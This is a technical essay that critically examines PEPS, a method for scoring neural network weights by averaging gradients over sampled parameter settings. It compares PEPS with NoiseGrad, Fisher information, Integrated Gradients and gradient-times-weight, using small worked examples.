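The weights in the convolutional layers of a network like this are usually at most a few hundredths in size. If everything moves together, a radius of 1 changes them by about 1 per cent. That may be too little to switch many neurons on or off, in which case the mean gradient will be close to the ordinary gradient, as it was in the example for movements below 1/3. A radius of 10,000 adds noise about a hundred times as large as the weights. The sampled settings can retain little of what the network learned, so the average mostly reflects random networks with the same architecture.

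Uniform draws from a ball of radius 10,000 practically never include networks close to the trained one, even though the ball contains them. In 11 million dimensions, more than 99.99 per cent of the ball's volume lies in the outermost millionth of its radius, so all 32 draws would land about 10,000 away from the trained network.

### Setting the noise by its effect

PEPS was not the first method to average gradients over inputs and weights together. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, did so to get cleaner heat maps of pixels. An older technique, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to a picture several times and averages the resulting explanations. NoiseGrad adds the noise to the network's weights instead, and FusionGrad does both:

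$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} E(x + \xi_j, W_i)$$

Here $\xi_j$ is noise added to the picture, $W_i$ is a noisy copy of the weights, and $E$ is any method for explaining inputs, such as the gradient with respect to each pixel. The double average has the same form as the one in PEPS, but $E$ scores pixels, so FusionGrad does not explain the weights.

Bykov and colleagues tested these methods on 256 pictures of handwritten digits pasted onto photographs. Averaging over noisy weights raised the faithfulness of plain gradients from 0.341 to 0.364, and FusionGrad raised it to 0.370. These gains are small compared with the variation between pictures. But FusionGrad made the explanations much steadier, lowering a measure of their sensitivity to small input changes from 0.076 to 0.015.

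Their way of choosing the amount of noise would also be useful for PEPS. They multiply each weight by a random number that averages 1, so a large weight moves further than a small one. They then set the noise level so that the network loses about 5 per cent of its advantage over guessing. For example, guessing among ten equally common classes gives 10 per cent accuracy. A classifier with 90 per cent accuracy therefore has an advantage of 80 percentage points, and the noise should lower its accuracy to 86 per cent. For FusionGrad, they halve the noise on both the picture and the weights.

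In their illustrations, this rule leads to noise of roughly 20 to 40 per cent of each weight. For a typical weight of 0.03, a 30 per cent change is about 0.01. A ball over all of ResNet-18 would need a radius of about 30 to move weights by that much, far from both 1 and 10,000. Even then, the ball would move every weight by about the same amount, so a weight of 0.5 would barely change while a weight of 0.001 would often change sign.

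## What do the mean, variance, stability and consistency of a weight's gradient measure?

The four PEPS measures each reduce a weight's many sampled gradients to a single number in a different way. Payne and colleagues first defined all four for pixels. For weights, they wrote out a formula only for the mean gradient, so applying the other three to weights takes some interpretation.

Let $g$ be the gradient of $F$ with respect to the weight we are scoring, and let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over all the pairs. In the one-neuron network, the nine gradients of $w$ were four 0s, two 3s and three 6s.

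### Mean gradient

The mean gradient is $\mathbb{E}[g]$, which was 2.67 for $w$. If we raise $w$ very slightly, the output rises by 2.67 times that amount on average over the nine pairs. A score of $-2.67$ would mean that the output falls by that much on average, so a large negative score indicates as much sensitivity as a large positive one.

A weight with a score near zero may have no effect on any of the inputs, or it may have strong effects that cancel, as in $F = \theta x$ for the inputs 3 and $-3$.

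The mean gradient also doesn't account for the weight's size. Suppose two weights, 0.5 and 0.001, both have a gradient of 2 throughout. Setting the first to zero changes the output by 1, but setting the second to zero changes it by only 0.002.

### Gradient variance

The variance measures how widely the gradients spread around their mean. For pixels, the formula is

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\nabla F(x) - \mathbb{E}_S[\nabla F])^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_S\big[\nabla F(x)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_S[\nabla F]^2$$

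The squares apply to each pixel's gradient separately, so each pixel gets its own variance. For a weight with gradient $g$, the variance is $\mathbb{E}[g^2] - \mathbb{E}[g]^2$. The squares of the nine gradients of $w$ average 14 and the square of their mean is 7.11, so the variance is 6.89.

A high variance means that the weight's effect depends heavily on the input, the parameter setting, or both. In this example, the average gradients for the three inputs are 0, 2 and 6, and the variance of those averages accounts for 6.22 of the total variance of 6.89. The remaining 0.67 comes from changes in $w$, which matter only for the input 1.5. So about 90 per cent of the variance would be there without PEPS's averaging over parameter settings.

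The variance also depends on whether a program averages the gradients over the inputs first. If it ran the three inputs as one batch and recorded only their average gradient at each setting, it would get 2, 3 and 3, with a variance of just 0.22.

A low variance doesn't mean that a weight is unimportant. The variance is zero for a weight that never affects the output, but it is also zero for a bias added directly to the output, whose gradient is always 1.

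A high variance doesn't always indicate something useful. In large networks, gradients can fluctuate rapidly as the input changes. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) treats this fluctuation as random noise on top of a smooth signal, and proposes a variant of IG that weights the points on the path to reduce the noise in the attributions. The same fluctuation would raise a weight's score in PEPS.

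The evidence for using gradient variance to score pixels is mixed. Payne and colleagues found that the object is easier to see in heat maps of gradient variance than in heat maps of the average gradient. With a radius of 1, gradient variance had a faithfulness correlation of 0.043, about twice the average gradient's and close to IG's. But it did worse than the average gradient on pixel flipping, a test that removes pixels in order of their scores and tracks how quickly the model's prediction degrades. It scored 0.344, against 0.245 for the average gradient, and lower is better.

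### The link to Fisher information

Gradient variance is closely related to a much older quantity. Fisher information measures how much data can reveal about a parameter. Suppose a network gives each label $y$ a probability $p_\theta(y|x)$. Let $s_j(x, y)$ be the gradient of the logarithm of that probability with respect to the parameter $\theta_j$. The Fisher information of $\theta_j$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y p_\theta(y|x)\, s_j(x, y)^2\Big]$$

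The sum weights each label by the probability the network gives it, so it is an average over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. The result is large if a small change in the parameter would change those predictions a lot. The Fisher information for all the parameters together is a matrix, and these single-parameter values are its diagonal entries.

Many researchers replace the drawn labels with the correct labels from the training set, which gives the empirical Fisher matrix. PEPS would compute its diagonal under three conditions: $F$ is the log-probability of the correct label, the locality radius is zero, and the statistic is the squared gradient. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, split the empirical Fisher matrix into a variance part and a part that comes from the mean. For one parameter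 and $N$ training examples with gradients $g_n$, their result amounts to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n g_n^2 = \mathrm{Var}(g) + \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n g_n\right)^2$$

Gradient variance is therefore the empirical Fisher value minus the squared mean. In a well-trained network, the log-probability gradients average nearly zero over the training set, so the variance and the empirical Fisher value are almost equal. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) defines the true Fisher as a covariance. Its labels are drawn from the network's own predictions, which makes the mean gradient exactly zero, so there is no squared mean to subtract.

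This link matters because researchers already use the Fisher diagonal to measure the importance of single weights. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) lists uses that include removing weights, merging networks and continual learning, which means training a network on new tasks without losing its ability to do the old ones. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) is a recent example of this last use.

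Elastic Weight Consolidation, a popular method for continual learning, penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its Fisher value on the old tasks. To test how much the way of calculating the Fisher matters, van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, trained a network on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in sequence. Final accuracy was 69.5 per cent without the penalty, 83.3 per cent with the empirical Fisher and 84.9 per cent with the exact Fisher. Squaring the summed gradients of 128 examples, instead of squaring each example's gradient, gave 83.4 per cent. Even the cruder versions therefore raised accuracy by about 14 points, but the experiment had no comparison in which every weight received the same penalty, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from penalising some weights more than others.

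Li and colleagues studied an estimate that takes even less computation. Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and they used this average in place of the Fisher diagonal. It performed about as well as the Fisher diagonal in six tests, and better than methods that use no Fisher values. The weights change during training, so Adam's average covers many parameter settings as well as many inputs, as PEPS does. Li and colleagues, however, regard the gradients from old settings as a source of error.

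The empirical Fisher has a serious weakness, which Kunstner and colleagues demonstrate with squared-error problems. It goes to zero as a network comes to fit its training data perfectly, because every example's loss gradient goes to zero, even though the loss still has curvature. That curvature determines how quickly the fit deteriorates when a weight changes.

The empirical and true Fisher values differ in the one-neuron network. Suppose again that it fits its three training examples perfectly at $w = 1$, and treat half the squared error as a negative log-probability, which assumes that the targets have normally distributed errors with a variance of 1. The empirical Fisher value at $w = 1$ is then 0. The true Fisher value is the average squared gradient of the output, $(0 + 9 + 36)/3 = 15$, which is also the curvature of the average loss.

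Averaging over parameter settings helps here, though this depends on using the loss as $F$. Over the three values of $w$, the loss gradients largely cancelled, so their mean is only 0.5, but their variance is 74. Near a minimum, a loss gradient is roughly the curvature times the displacement, which for the input 3 at $w = 1.5$ is $36 \times 0.5 = 18$. A high variance therefore means that the loss rises steeply on both sides of the trained value, which neither the mean gradient nor the empirical Fisher detects.

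If $F$ is the output instead, subtracting the squared mean discards information about the average effect of $w$ on the output. At $w = 1$, the mean squared output gradient is 15, which is the true Fisher value. Subtracting the square of the average effect, 9, leaves a variance of 6. Leaving out the subtraction would keep the measure closer to Fisher information.

### Stability

Stability compares each gradient with the direction in which the sample lies. For pixels, with $x_0$ as the original picture, it is

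$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{(x - x_0) \cdot \nabla F(x)}{\|x - x_0\|\,\|\nabla F(x)\|}\right]$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the displacement from $x_0$ and the gradient at $x$. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and $-1$ if they point in opposite directions.

A cosine over a whole picture would give only one number for the picture, so Payne and colleagues used pairs of colour channels to get one for each pixel. A pixel's red and green values, for example, form a vector of two numbers. Weights have no colour channels, and Payne and colleagues don't specify which vectors they use for them. A cosine over all the network's parameters would give every weight the same score, so it couldn't rank them. The simplest reading is that each weight forms its own vector of one number.

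There are only two directions on a line, so the cosine of two single numbers is 1 if they have the same sign and $-1$ if they don't. With $\theta_j^0$ as the weight's trained value, stability becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sign}(\theta_j - \theta_j^0)\ \mathrm{sign}(g)\big]$$

For $w$, the displacement is $-0.5$, 0 or 0.5. Where either the displacement or the gradient is 0, the cosine would require dividing by zero, so it is undefined:

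| Input | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 1$ (trained) | $w = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.5$ | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| $x = 1.5$ | undefined | undefined | 1 |
| $x = 3$ | $-1$ | undefined | 1 |

The average of the three defined cases is 1/3. If we count the undefined cases as 0, the average is 1/9. Payne and colleagues don't explain how they treat zeros. In PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, the function *torch.nn.functional.cosine_similarity* raises any vector length below a hundred-millionth to a hundred-millionth, so a zero vector gets a cosine of 0. If they used this function with its default settings, the average for $w$ would be 1/9.

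Random sampling almost never picks exactly the trained value, so zero displacements hardly matter. Zero gradients are more common, because an inactive ReLU zeroes the gradient of every weight feeding into it. They are rarer in convolutional layers, which apply each weight at many positions in the image. The gradient of such a weight is zero only if the contributions from those positions are all zero or cancel out.

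A stability of 1 means that the gradient is positive whenever the weight is above its trained value and negative whenever it is below. $F$ then rises in both directions, so it has a local minimum at the trained value. With a stability of $-1$, $F$ has a local maximum there. If $F$ rises steadily as the weight increases, samples above the trained value give 1 and samples below it give $-1$, so the true stability is 0.

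With few samples, chance can produce a score well away from 0. If 20 of 32 parameter settings happen to raise a weight whose gradient is always positive, its stability is $(20 - 12)/32 = 0.25$. The typical error for such a weight is about 0.18. Payne and colleagues use 32 settings in their pruning experiments, so modest differences in stability between weights may be due to chance alone.

### Does stability detect an optimum?

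Payne and colleagues call an input stable if the gradients around it point back toward it, which they take to mean that it is a local optimum. Since gradients point uphill, this pattern indicates a maximum. But their formula measures the cosine between each gradient and the displacement away from the input, which is $-1$ when the gradient points straight back. The inputs they describe as most stable therefore get the lowest scores, and minima get the highest.

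They find recognisable patterns in the stability heat maps only at small radii, and suggest that at larger radii the picture is probably no longer a local optimum. However, there is little reason to expect a picture to be an optimum at any radius, since training adjusts the parameters, not the pictures. The intuition makes more sense for weights, provided that $F$ is what training optimises.

Training a classifier usually means minimising the negative log-probability of the correct labels, summed over the training set. If $F$ is this loss, well-trained weights should lie near a minimum and have positive stability. If $F$ is the log-probability itself, they should lie near a maximum and have negative stability. If $F$ is the raw score for the correct class, we have no reason to expect either, because the score may keep rising as a weight increases. In the one-neuron network, the stability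 is 1 over the defined cases when $F$ is the loss, compared with 1/3 when $F$ is the output.

But that network fits every example perfectly. Training usually finds a minimum of the average loss, which isn't necessarily a minimum for each example. Consider $F = \theta x$ with two training examples that both have input 1 but have targets 0 and 2. The average loss is lowest at the trained value, $\theta = 1$. At $\theta = 1.5$, the squared-error gradients are 1.5 and $-0.5$, and at $\theta = 0.5$ they are 0.5 and $-1.5$. At both values, one gradient points toward the trained value and the other points away from it, so stability is 0. Averaging the two gradients before taking the sign would give a stability of 1.

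Detection is even harder when all the weights move together. The sign of one weight's gradient may then depend mostly on how the other weights moved, which pushes the gradient's stability toward 0 even at a true minimum. A stability near 0 is therefore not evidence that training failed to reach an optimum.

### Consistency

Consistency compares each gradient with the gradient at the centre:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{\nabla F(x) \cdot \nabla F(x_0)}{\|\nabla F(x)\|\,\|\nabla F(x_0)\|}\right]$$

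The idea is that gradients pointing the same way as the one at the centre are consistent with one another. (Payne and colleagues also describe consistency as measuring disagreement, but high values indicate agreement.)

For weights, the centre needs a choice. PEPS has one trained parameter setting but many inputs, and each input gives its own gradient at that setting. The natural comparison keeps the input the same:

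$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sign}(g(x, \theta))\ \mathrm{sign}(g(x, \theta^0))\big]$$

Comparing every gradient with the average gradient at the trained setting $\theta^0$, rather than with the gradient at $\theta^0$ for the same input, can change the consistency. For example, in the network $F = \theta x$ with inputs 3 and $-1$, the gradients are 3 and $-1$ whatever the value of $\theta$. Each equals the trained network's gradient for the same input, so the consistency is 1. The average gradient is 1, which agrees in sign with 3 but not with $-1$, so comparing with the average gives a consistency of 0.

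For $w$ in the one-neuron network, the gradients at the trained setting are 0, 3 and 6. Because the first gradient is 0, the sign comparison is undefined for the input 0.5 at every setting. It is also undefined for the input 1.5 at $w = 0.5$. The signs agree in the other five cases, so consistency is 1 over the defined cases. If undefined cases count as 0, consistency is 5/9, and the score then depends on both whether the gradient keeps its sign and how often the neuron is on.

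A consistency near 1 means raising the weight changes $F$ in the same direction at the sampled settings as in the trained network. A value near 0 means the direction in the trained network does not predict the direction at the sampled settings, and a negative value means the two directions are usually opposite. Consistency is therefore more useful for checking the ordinary gradient than for measuring a weight's importance.

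Consistency also depends on the radius and on which parameters move. Very small movements rarely change a gradient's sign, so nearly every weight with a nonzero gradient has a consistency close to 1. In the one-neuron network, the gradient of $w$ is $vx$ when the neuron is on. With positive inputs, this gradient can reverse sign only if $v$ does, so moving $w$ alone never reverses it, however large the radius. If $v$ also moves, it is negative about half the time at a very large radius, and the consistency of $w$ falls toward 0. The gradient of $v$ is the neuron's activation, which is never negative, so the consistency of $v$ is 1 wherever it is defined. The two weights differ because of their positions in the network, regardless of training.

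If $F$ is the loss and the network fits its data perfectly, consistency is uninformative because every gradient at the trained setting is 0. In a classifier that fits well but not perfectly, those gradients are tiny, but each still contributes 1 or $-1$.

Stability, like consistency, doesn't depend on the gradient's overall scale. If $v$ were 0.002 instead of 2, $w$ would affect the output a thousand times less, but its stability and consistency would not change.

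## Does the average keep the guarantees of Integrated Gradients?

Payne and colleagues sample parameter settings as they sampled pictures, hoping to read the scores of weights "using the same theory as for input and feature attributions". For IG, that theory is largely a set of guarantees. The mean gradient keeps one of them, since a weight that never affects the output still gets a score of zero. But its scores don't add up to a change in output, and they can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

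In their paper on pixels, Payne and colleagues leave checking for such guarantees to future work. They also write that any guarantees would depend on approximating the integral well, which suggests that enough samples would secure them. But completeness fails however many samples are used, because even the exact average lacks a factor that completeness requires.

### The missing displacement

IG's completeness depends on its displacement factor. Payne and colleagues drop this factor when they move from the path form of IG to the average gradient over a set, and the PEPS formula also lacks it.

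For the saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, with a baseline of 0, leaving out the displacement halves the score from 1 to 1/2. This only changes the score's units when there is one input, but with several it changes how the inputs compare, because each has its own displacement. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of $(1, 0)$, IG gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. The average gradients along the same line are 1/2 and 1, so $x_1$ gets half as much as $x_2$ even though its value is the same at the baseline and the input.

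IG fits the framework again once the statistic $A$ includes the displacement. Expected Gradients needs a further change, because $A$ depends only on the network and the sampled point, and one point can lie on the paths from several baselines. If the input is 2 and the baselines are 0 and 1, the point 1.5 lies on both paths, with a displacement of 2 on one and 1 on the other. The simplest fix is to sample pairs of a baseline and a position, as Erion and colleagues do, so that each sample includes its baseline.

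Payne and colleagues object to the related practice of multiplying a heat map by the original picture before displaying it, which makes the map look misleadingly like the picture. With a black baseline, the displacement is the picture itself, so the objection also applies to IG's own factor. The objection is reasonable for heat maps, but the scores don't add up without the factor.

The sum of the mean gradients over all parameters is the rate at which the average output changes when every parameter rises by the same small amount. That is an unusual change to make to a network, and we learn little from the sum about how the network produced its output.

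### Variants of IG that know what they lose

Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah (2025) deliberately give up completeness in *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification*. They keep IG's displacement factor but multiply the gradient at each position $\alpha$ on the path by a weight $g(\alpha)$, which lets the user emphasise gradients close to the baseline or the input. They prove that the method still treats irrelevant and interchangeable inputs as IG does, and still gives equal scores for equal functions. It satisfies completeness in general only if $g$ is 1 throughout.

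*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* computes the shortfall, called the completeness residual. If $F'(\alpha)$ is the rate at which the output changes along the path, the residual is

$$R = \int_0^1 \big(1 - g(\alpha)\big)\, F'(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

In their experiment on brain scans, Kamalov and colleagues use $g(\alpha) = e^{\alpha}$. If the output rises steadily along the path, the scores add up to $e - 1$, or about 1.72, times the change in output. For the saturated function, which rises only in the first half of the path, they add up to 1.30 times the change, so no single correction factor would restore the right total. This matters little for the heat maps, because the researchers clip and normalise the scores.

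*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* averages IG over baselines spread along the line from the original baseline to the input. When the baselines are spread evenly, this is the same as setting $g(\alpha) = \alpha$. The scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output along the path. For the saturated function, this sum is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$.

In return, the paper reports that the variance caused by noisy gradients falls by two-thirds. Much of that reduction comes from shrinking the scores. For a linear function, the scores are half of IG's, but the standard deviation of the noise is about 58 per cent of IG's, so the noise is larger relative to the score.

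Both methods still define a total that can be compared with the change in output. For the mean gradient of a weight, a residual can be computed only after choosing a displacement.

### Putting the displacement back

We could try to repair PEPS by treating every sampled parameter setting as a baseline and applying Expected Gradients to the parameters. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes a similar average for inputs, with baselines commonly drawn from a normal distribution centred on the input being explained. For parameters, the scores would add up to the trained network's output minus the average output over the ball.

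This restores completeness but nearly wipes out the scores. Neither paper by Payne and colleagues includes this calculation, but we can do it for the earlier network:

$$F = v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w x + b)$$

Let $b = -1$, $v = 2$ and the trained $w$ be 1, and let $w$ take every value between 0.5 and 1.5 equally often while $b$ and $v$ stay fixed. Only $w$ moves, so its score for each input is the whole difference between the trained output and the average output:

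| Input | Output at $w = 1$ | Average output | Complete score of $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.5$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x = 1.5$ | 1 | 1.04 | $-0.04$ |
| $x = 3$ | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The average score is about $-0.014$, while the mean gradient over the same interval is 2.83. For the input 3, the output rises steadily with $w$, so the positive scores from baselines below 1 nearly cancel the negative scores from baselines above 1. Averaging over a ball centred on the trained parameters cancels the linear part of every weight's effect in the same way, leaving only the effect of curvature.

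We therefore have a good reason to leave the displacement out of an average over such a ball, although Payne and colleagues don't give it. Completeness is useful only if the baseline is something we want to compare the trained network with. The average of the network's neighbours on all sides is a poor baseline, because a weight with a strong and steady effect makes no difference to that comparison.

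### What the ball average does compute

The mean gradient is an exact gradient, but of a different function. Define the smoothed output $\bar F$ as the average output of many jittered copies of the network, where $u$ is a random displacement from the ball around zero:

$$\bar F(x, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[F(x, \theta + u)\big]$$

Differentiating both sides, and moving the derivative inside the average, gives

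$$\nabla_\theta \bar F(x, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\nabla_\theta F(x, \theta + u)\big]$$

At the trained parameters, the right-hand side is the PEPS mean gradient for one input. Averaging both sides over the inputs gives the full score. Sarpong and Commey state the same identity for SmoothGrad, which adds noise to the image, and replacing the image with the parameters gives the version here. The identity holds for ReLU networks because their output is continuous and its kinks have zero volume in the ball.

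PEPS therefore measures how the average output of a set of similar networks changes when we shift the same weight in all of them. The same argument applies to NoiseGrad, the method by Bykov and colleagues that adds noise to the weights to clean up heat maps. When the explanation is a plain gradient, NoiseGrad's average explanation is the gradient of the networks' average output with respect to the pixels.

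Because the score is a mean gradient, a weight that none of the averaged networks uses gets a score of 0. The mean gradient is also linear, so the scores for "dog score minus cat score" equal the dog scores minus the cat scores. This equality doesn't hold for gradient variance, stability or consistency. Sarpong and Commey point out that it also fails if you take absolute values before averaging, as many users of SmoothGrad do.

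The smoothed output also shows how little the trained network itself may contribute. If only one weight moves, between $w - \rho$ and $w + \rho$, its average gradient is the total change in output divided by the distance:

$$\frac{F(w + \rho) - F(w - \rho)}{2\rho}$$

This is why the score of 2.83 equals the rise in the average output between $w = 0.5$ and $w = 1.5$. The calculation doesn't use the output at the trained value $w = 1$.

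The same is true when $n$ parameters move together. The divergence theorem, which turns an integral over a volume into one over its surface, gives the mean gradient of parameter $j$ as

$$\frac{n}{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[s_j\, F(x, \theta + \rho s)\big]$$

where $s$ is a random direction of length 1. This formula uses only networks at a distance of exactly $\rho$ from the trained one. We could alter the output everywhere inside the ball, including at its centre, and as long as it stayed continuous and piecewise smooth and kept its values on the surface, no weight's exact score would change.

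At a small radius this is harmless, because the networks on the surface behave almost like the trained one. At a radius of 10,000, the exact score depends entirely on networks that are little like the trained network it is supposed to explain. IG's path also passes through unfamiliar points, but it ends at the actual input, and the scores have to account for the output there.

### A complete integral over inputs and parameters

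If we want an integral over inputs and parameters that satisfies completeness, we can treat both as one long list of inputs and apply IG to it. The natural baseline sets everything to zero, and the path runs straight from $(0, 0)$ to $(x, \theta)$. The score of parameter $j$ is then

$$\theta_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_j}(\alpha x, \alpha \theta)\, d\alpha$$

The score for each input uses the same formula, with $x_i$ in place of $\theta_j$. The proof of completeness for IG applies unchanged, so the scores of all the inputs and parameters add up to $F(x, \theta) - F(0, 0)$. PEPS uses a different integral, and the following derivation is not in Payne and colleagues' papers.

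We can solve the integral exactly for a plain ReLU network with $L$ layers of weights and no biases. Multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha$, and so does multiplying all the weights of any one layer by $\alpha$. The path scales the input and all $L$ layers by $\alpha$ at once, so the output at position $\alpha$ is $\alpha^{L+1} F(x, \theta)$.

The gradient for a weight passes through the input and the other $L - 1$ layers, which is $L$ factors of $\alpha$. At position $\alpha$ it is therefore $\alpha^L$ times its value at the end of the path. The average of $\alpha^L$ between 0 and 1 is $1/(L+1)$, so the score of parameter $j$ is

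$$\frac{1}{L+1}\ \theta_j\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_j}(x, \theta)$$

This is gradient times weight, divided by a constant. Since the output is proportional to the weights of each layer, gradient times weight adds up to $F$ within every layer, and gradient times input adds up to $F$ as well. The input and each of the $L$ layers therefore get exactly $F/(L+1)$. (Sarpong and Commey write that gradient times input satisfies completeness only for linear functions. That is too strict, because bias-free ReLU networks satisfy it too.)

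We can check the result on $F = v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w x)$ with $x = 3$, $w = 1$ and $v = 2$. The output is 6 and there are two layers of weights, so each score should be a third of 6:

| | Value | Gradient at the end of the path | Average gradient along the path | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 2 |
| $w$ | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| $v$ | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In such a network, the integral equals gradient times weight divided by $L + 1$, so it ranks the weights in the same order and can be computed with a single backward pass per input.

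The split between layers is also uninformative. In a network with ten layers of weights, each layer gets one eleventh of the output for every input, both before and after training, however many weights it has. Only the split within a layer depends on what the network has learned.

Even the equal shares depend on the choice of path. Suppose we raise the weights from zero to their trained values while the input is still zero, and then move the input. The output stays at 0 during the first step, so the weights get nothing and the input gets all 6 units. If the input moves first, it gets nothing and the weights share the 6. All three paths satisfy completeness. The symmetry requirement singles out the straight line for IG, but it helps little here because a pixel and a weight are hardly interchangeable in the way two pixels may be.

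The simple formula, gradient times value divided by 3, doesn't hold when there are biases. If we add $b = -1$ to the example, the output is 4. Along the path, the neuron receives $3\alpha^2 - \alpha$, which is negative until $\alpha$ reaches 1/3. The integral gives 1.93 to $x$, 1.93 to $w$, 1.04 to $v$ and $-0.89$ to $b$, which add up to 4 apart from rounding. The simple formula would give 2, 2, 1.33 and $-0.67$, which add up to 4.67.

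The integral does add information here, but about a network in which every weight, bias and input has shrunk by the same proportion. It's hard to see why someone studying the trained network would want that. Residual networks such as ResNet-18 also depart from the formula, because their shortcuts skip layers, so different routes to the output pass through different numbers of weights.

### Gradient times weight and the choice of displacement

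Gradient times weight can also be justified without a path. A small change to a weight changes the output by roughly the gradient times that change. Setting a weight to zero changes it by minus its value, so the output should fall by about the weight times its gradient.

The estimate is exact if the output is linear in the weight between zero and the weight's current value. The network with $b = -1$ does not meet this condition at the input 3, because the neuron switches off once $w$ falls below 1/3. Gradient times weight for $w$ is 6, but setting $w$ to zero lowers the output by only 4, from 4 to 0. IG applied to $w$ alone, with a baseline of zero, gives the correct value of 4.

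*Task-Circuit Quantization* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2025) uses a displacement other than zero to compress language models. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few allowed values. The paper's method, TACQ, keeps a small share of the weights, usually about 0.35 per cent, at full 16-bit precision and rounds the rest. It aims to protect the weights that would do the most damage if rounded.

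They estimate the damage from rounding a weight by multiplying the absolute gradient of the loss by the distance between the weight's trained and rounded values. In IG terms, the rounded value is the baseline, and a single gradient at the trained value replaces the average gradient along the path. This baseline makes sense because the rounded network is a real alternative to the trained one.

On its own, though, this estimate gives almost nothing to a weight that already lies close to an allowed value, even if the network depends heavily on it. Xiao and colleagues want to protect generally important weights as well, so they multiply by the weight's own size:

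$$|W_{ij}| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}\right| \cdot \left|Q(W_{ij}) - W_{ij}\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $Q(W_{ij})$ is the rounded weight. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model, answers 73.5 per cent of questions correctly on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. When compressed to about 2 bits per weight, it answered 36.1 per cent correctly with TACQ and 20.1 per cent with the best competing method. Scores with a displacement can be useful for single weights, but this experiment compares complete compression methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the displacement.

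### Rescaling a neuron

The size of a weight also matters for a more basic reason. In $F = v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w x)$, we can replace $w$ by $10w$ and $v$ by $v/10$. The neuron's activation becomes ten times larger and the next weight makes it ten times smaller again, so the output stays the same for every input. The gradients for the weights do not:

| | $w = 1$, $v = 2$ | $w = 10$, $v = 0.2$ |
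|---|---|---|
| Output at $x = 3$ | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient for $w$ | 6 | 0.6 |
| Gradient for $v$ | 3 | 30 |
| Gradient times weight for $w$ | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient times weight for $v$ | 6 | 6 |

The weight $w$ has the larger gradient in the first network, while $v$ does in the second, by a factor of 50. Ranking the weights by gradient therefore gives opposite orders for two networks with identical outputs. Gradient times weight is the same in both, because the factor of 10 in the weight cancels the factor of 1/10 in its gradient.

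Erion and colleagues write that any attribution method based on a network's gradients satisfies implementation invariance. That is true for gradients with respect to the inputs, which depend only on the function the network computes, but not for gradients with respect to the weights, which depend on how the network computes it. Sundararajan and colleagues motivate the requirement with a case where two sets of parameter values give the same function and training could end at either. They consider it undesirable for the inputs' scores to depend on which set training reaches.

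We can't apply the requirement to weights unchanged, because two networks that compute the same function may have different numbers of weights. A weight's score should arguably also depend on the implementation, since that is what it describes. Adding 0.1 to $w$ changes the output by 0.6 in the first network and by 0.06 in the second, so the gradient correctly measures sensitivity to a fixed change in both.

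But 0.1 is a tenth of $w$ in the first network and a hundredth in the second, so the comparison depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Setting $w$ to zero removes the entire output of 6 in either network. If importance means what the network would lose without the weight, both versions of $w$ are equally important, and the gradient alone doesn't show this.

Gradient times weight is not fully independent of the implementation either. If we split the hidden neuron into two copies, each with $w = 1$ and an outgoing weight of 1 instead of 2, the function stays the same, but each copy of $w$ gets a score of 3 instead of 6. We could also add two neurons that cancel, both with an incoming weight of 1 and with outgoing weights of 5 and $-5$. Together they never affect the output, yet at $x = 3$ their outgoing weights get scores of 15 and $-15$. Those scores correctly predict the effect of removing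 one of the two weights, but they don't show that neither weight is needed to compute the function.

Large networks have the same freedom to rescale. Each hidden neuron in a plain ReLU network can have its own factor, as can each filter in a convolutional network. Payne and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that would favour $w = 1$ and $v = 2$ over $w = 10$ and $v = 0.2$. They prune the same proportion of weights from every layer, so weights are compared only with others in their layer. This mostly prevents a layer's unusual scale from affecting which weights are removed, but it doesn't help when filters in the same layer have different scales.

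TACQ has a mild form of the problem. If we multiply all the weights entering a neuron by 10, their rounding errors also grow tenfold, because TACQ sets the allowed values from the smallest and largest weight in each row. The gradient shrinks tenfold, so its product with either the weight or the rounding error stays the same. But the final formula multiplies the weight and the rounding error by only one gradient, so the score becomes ten times larger. Xiao and colleagues left out the second gradient because they found that squaring it rarely mattered.

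### Why a ball of fixed radius depends on scale

Multiplying the mean gradient by the weight would not be enough to make PEPS immune to rescaling. Sampling from a ball of fixed radius changes large and small weights by similar amounts, so rescaling a neuron changes which functions the sampled networks compute.

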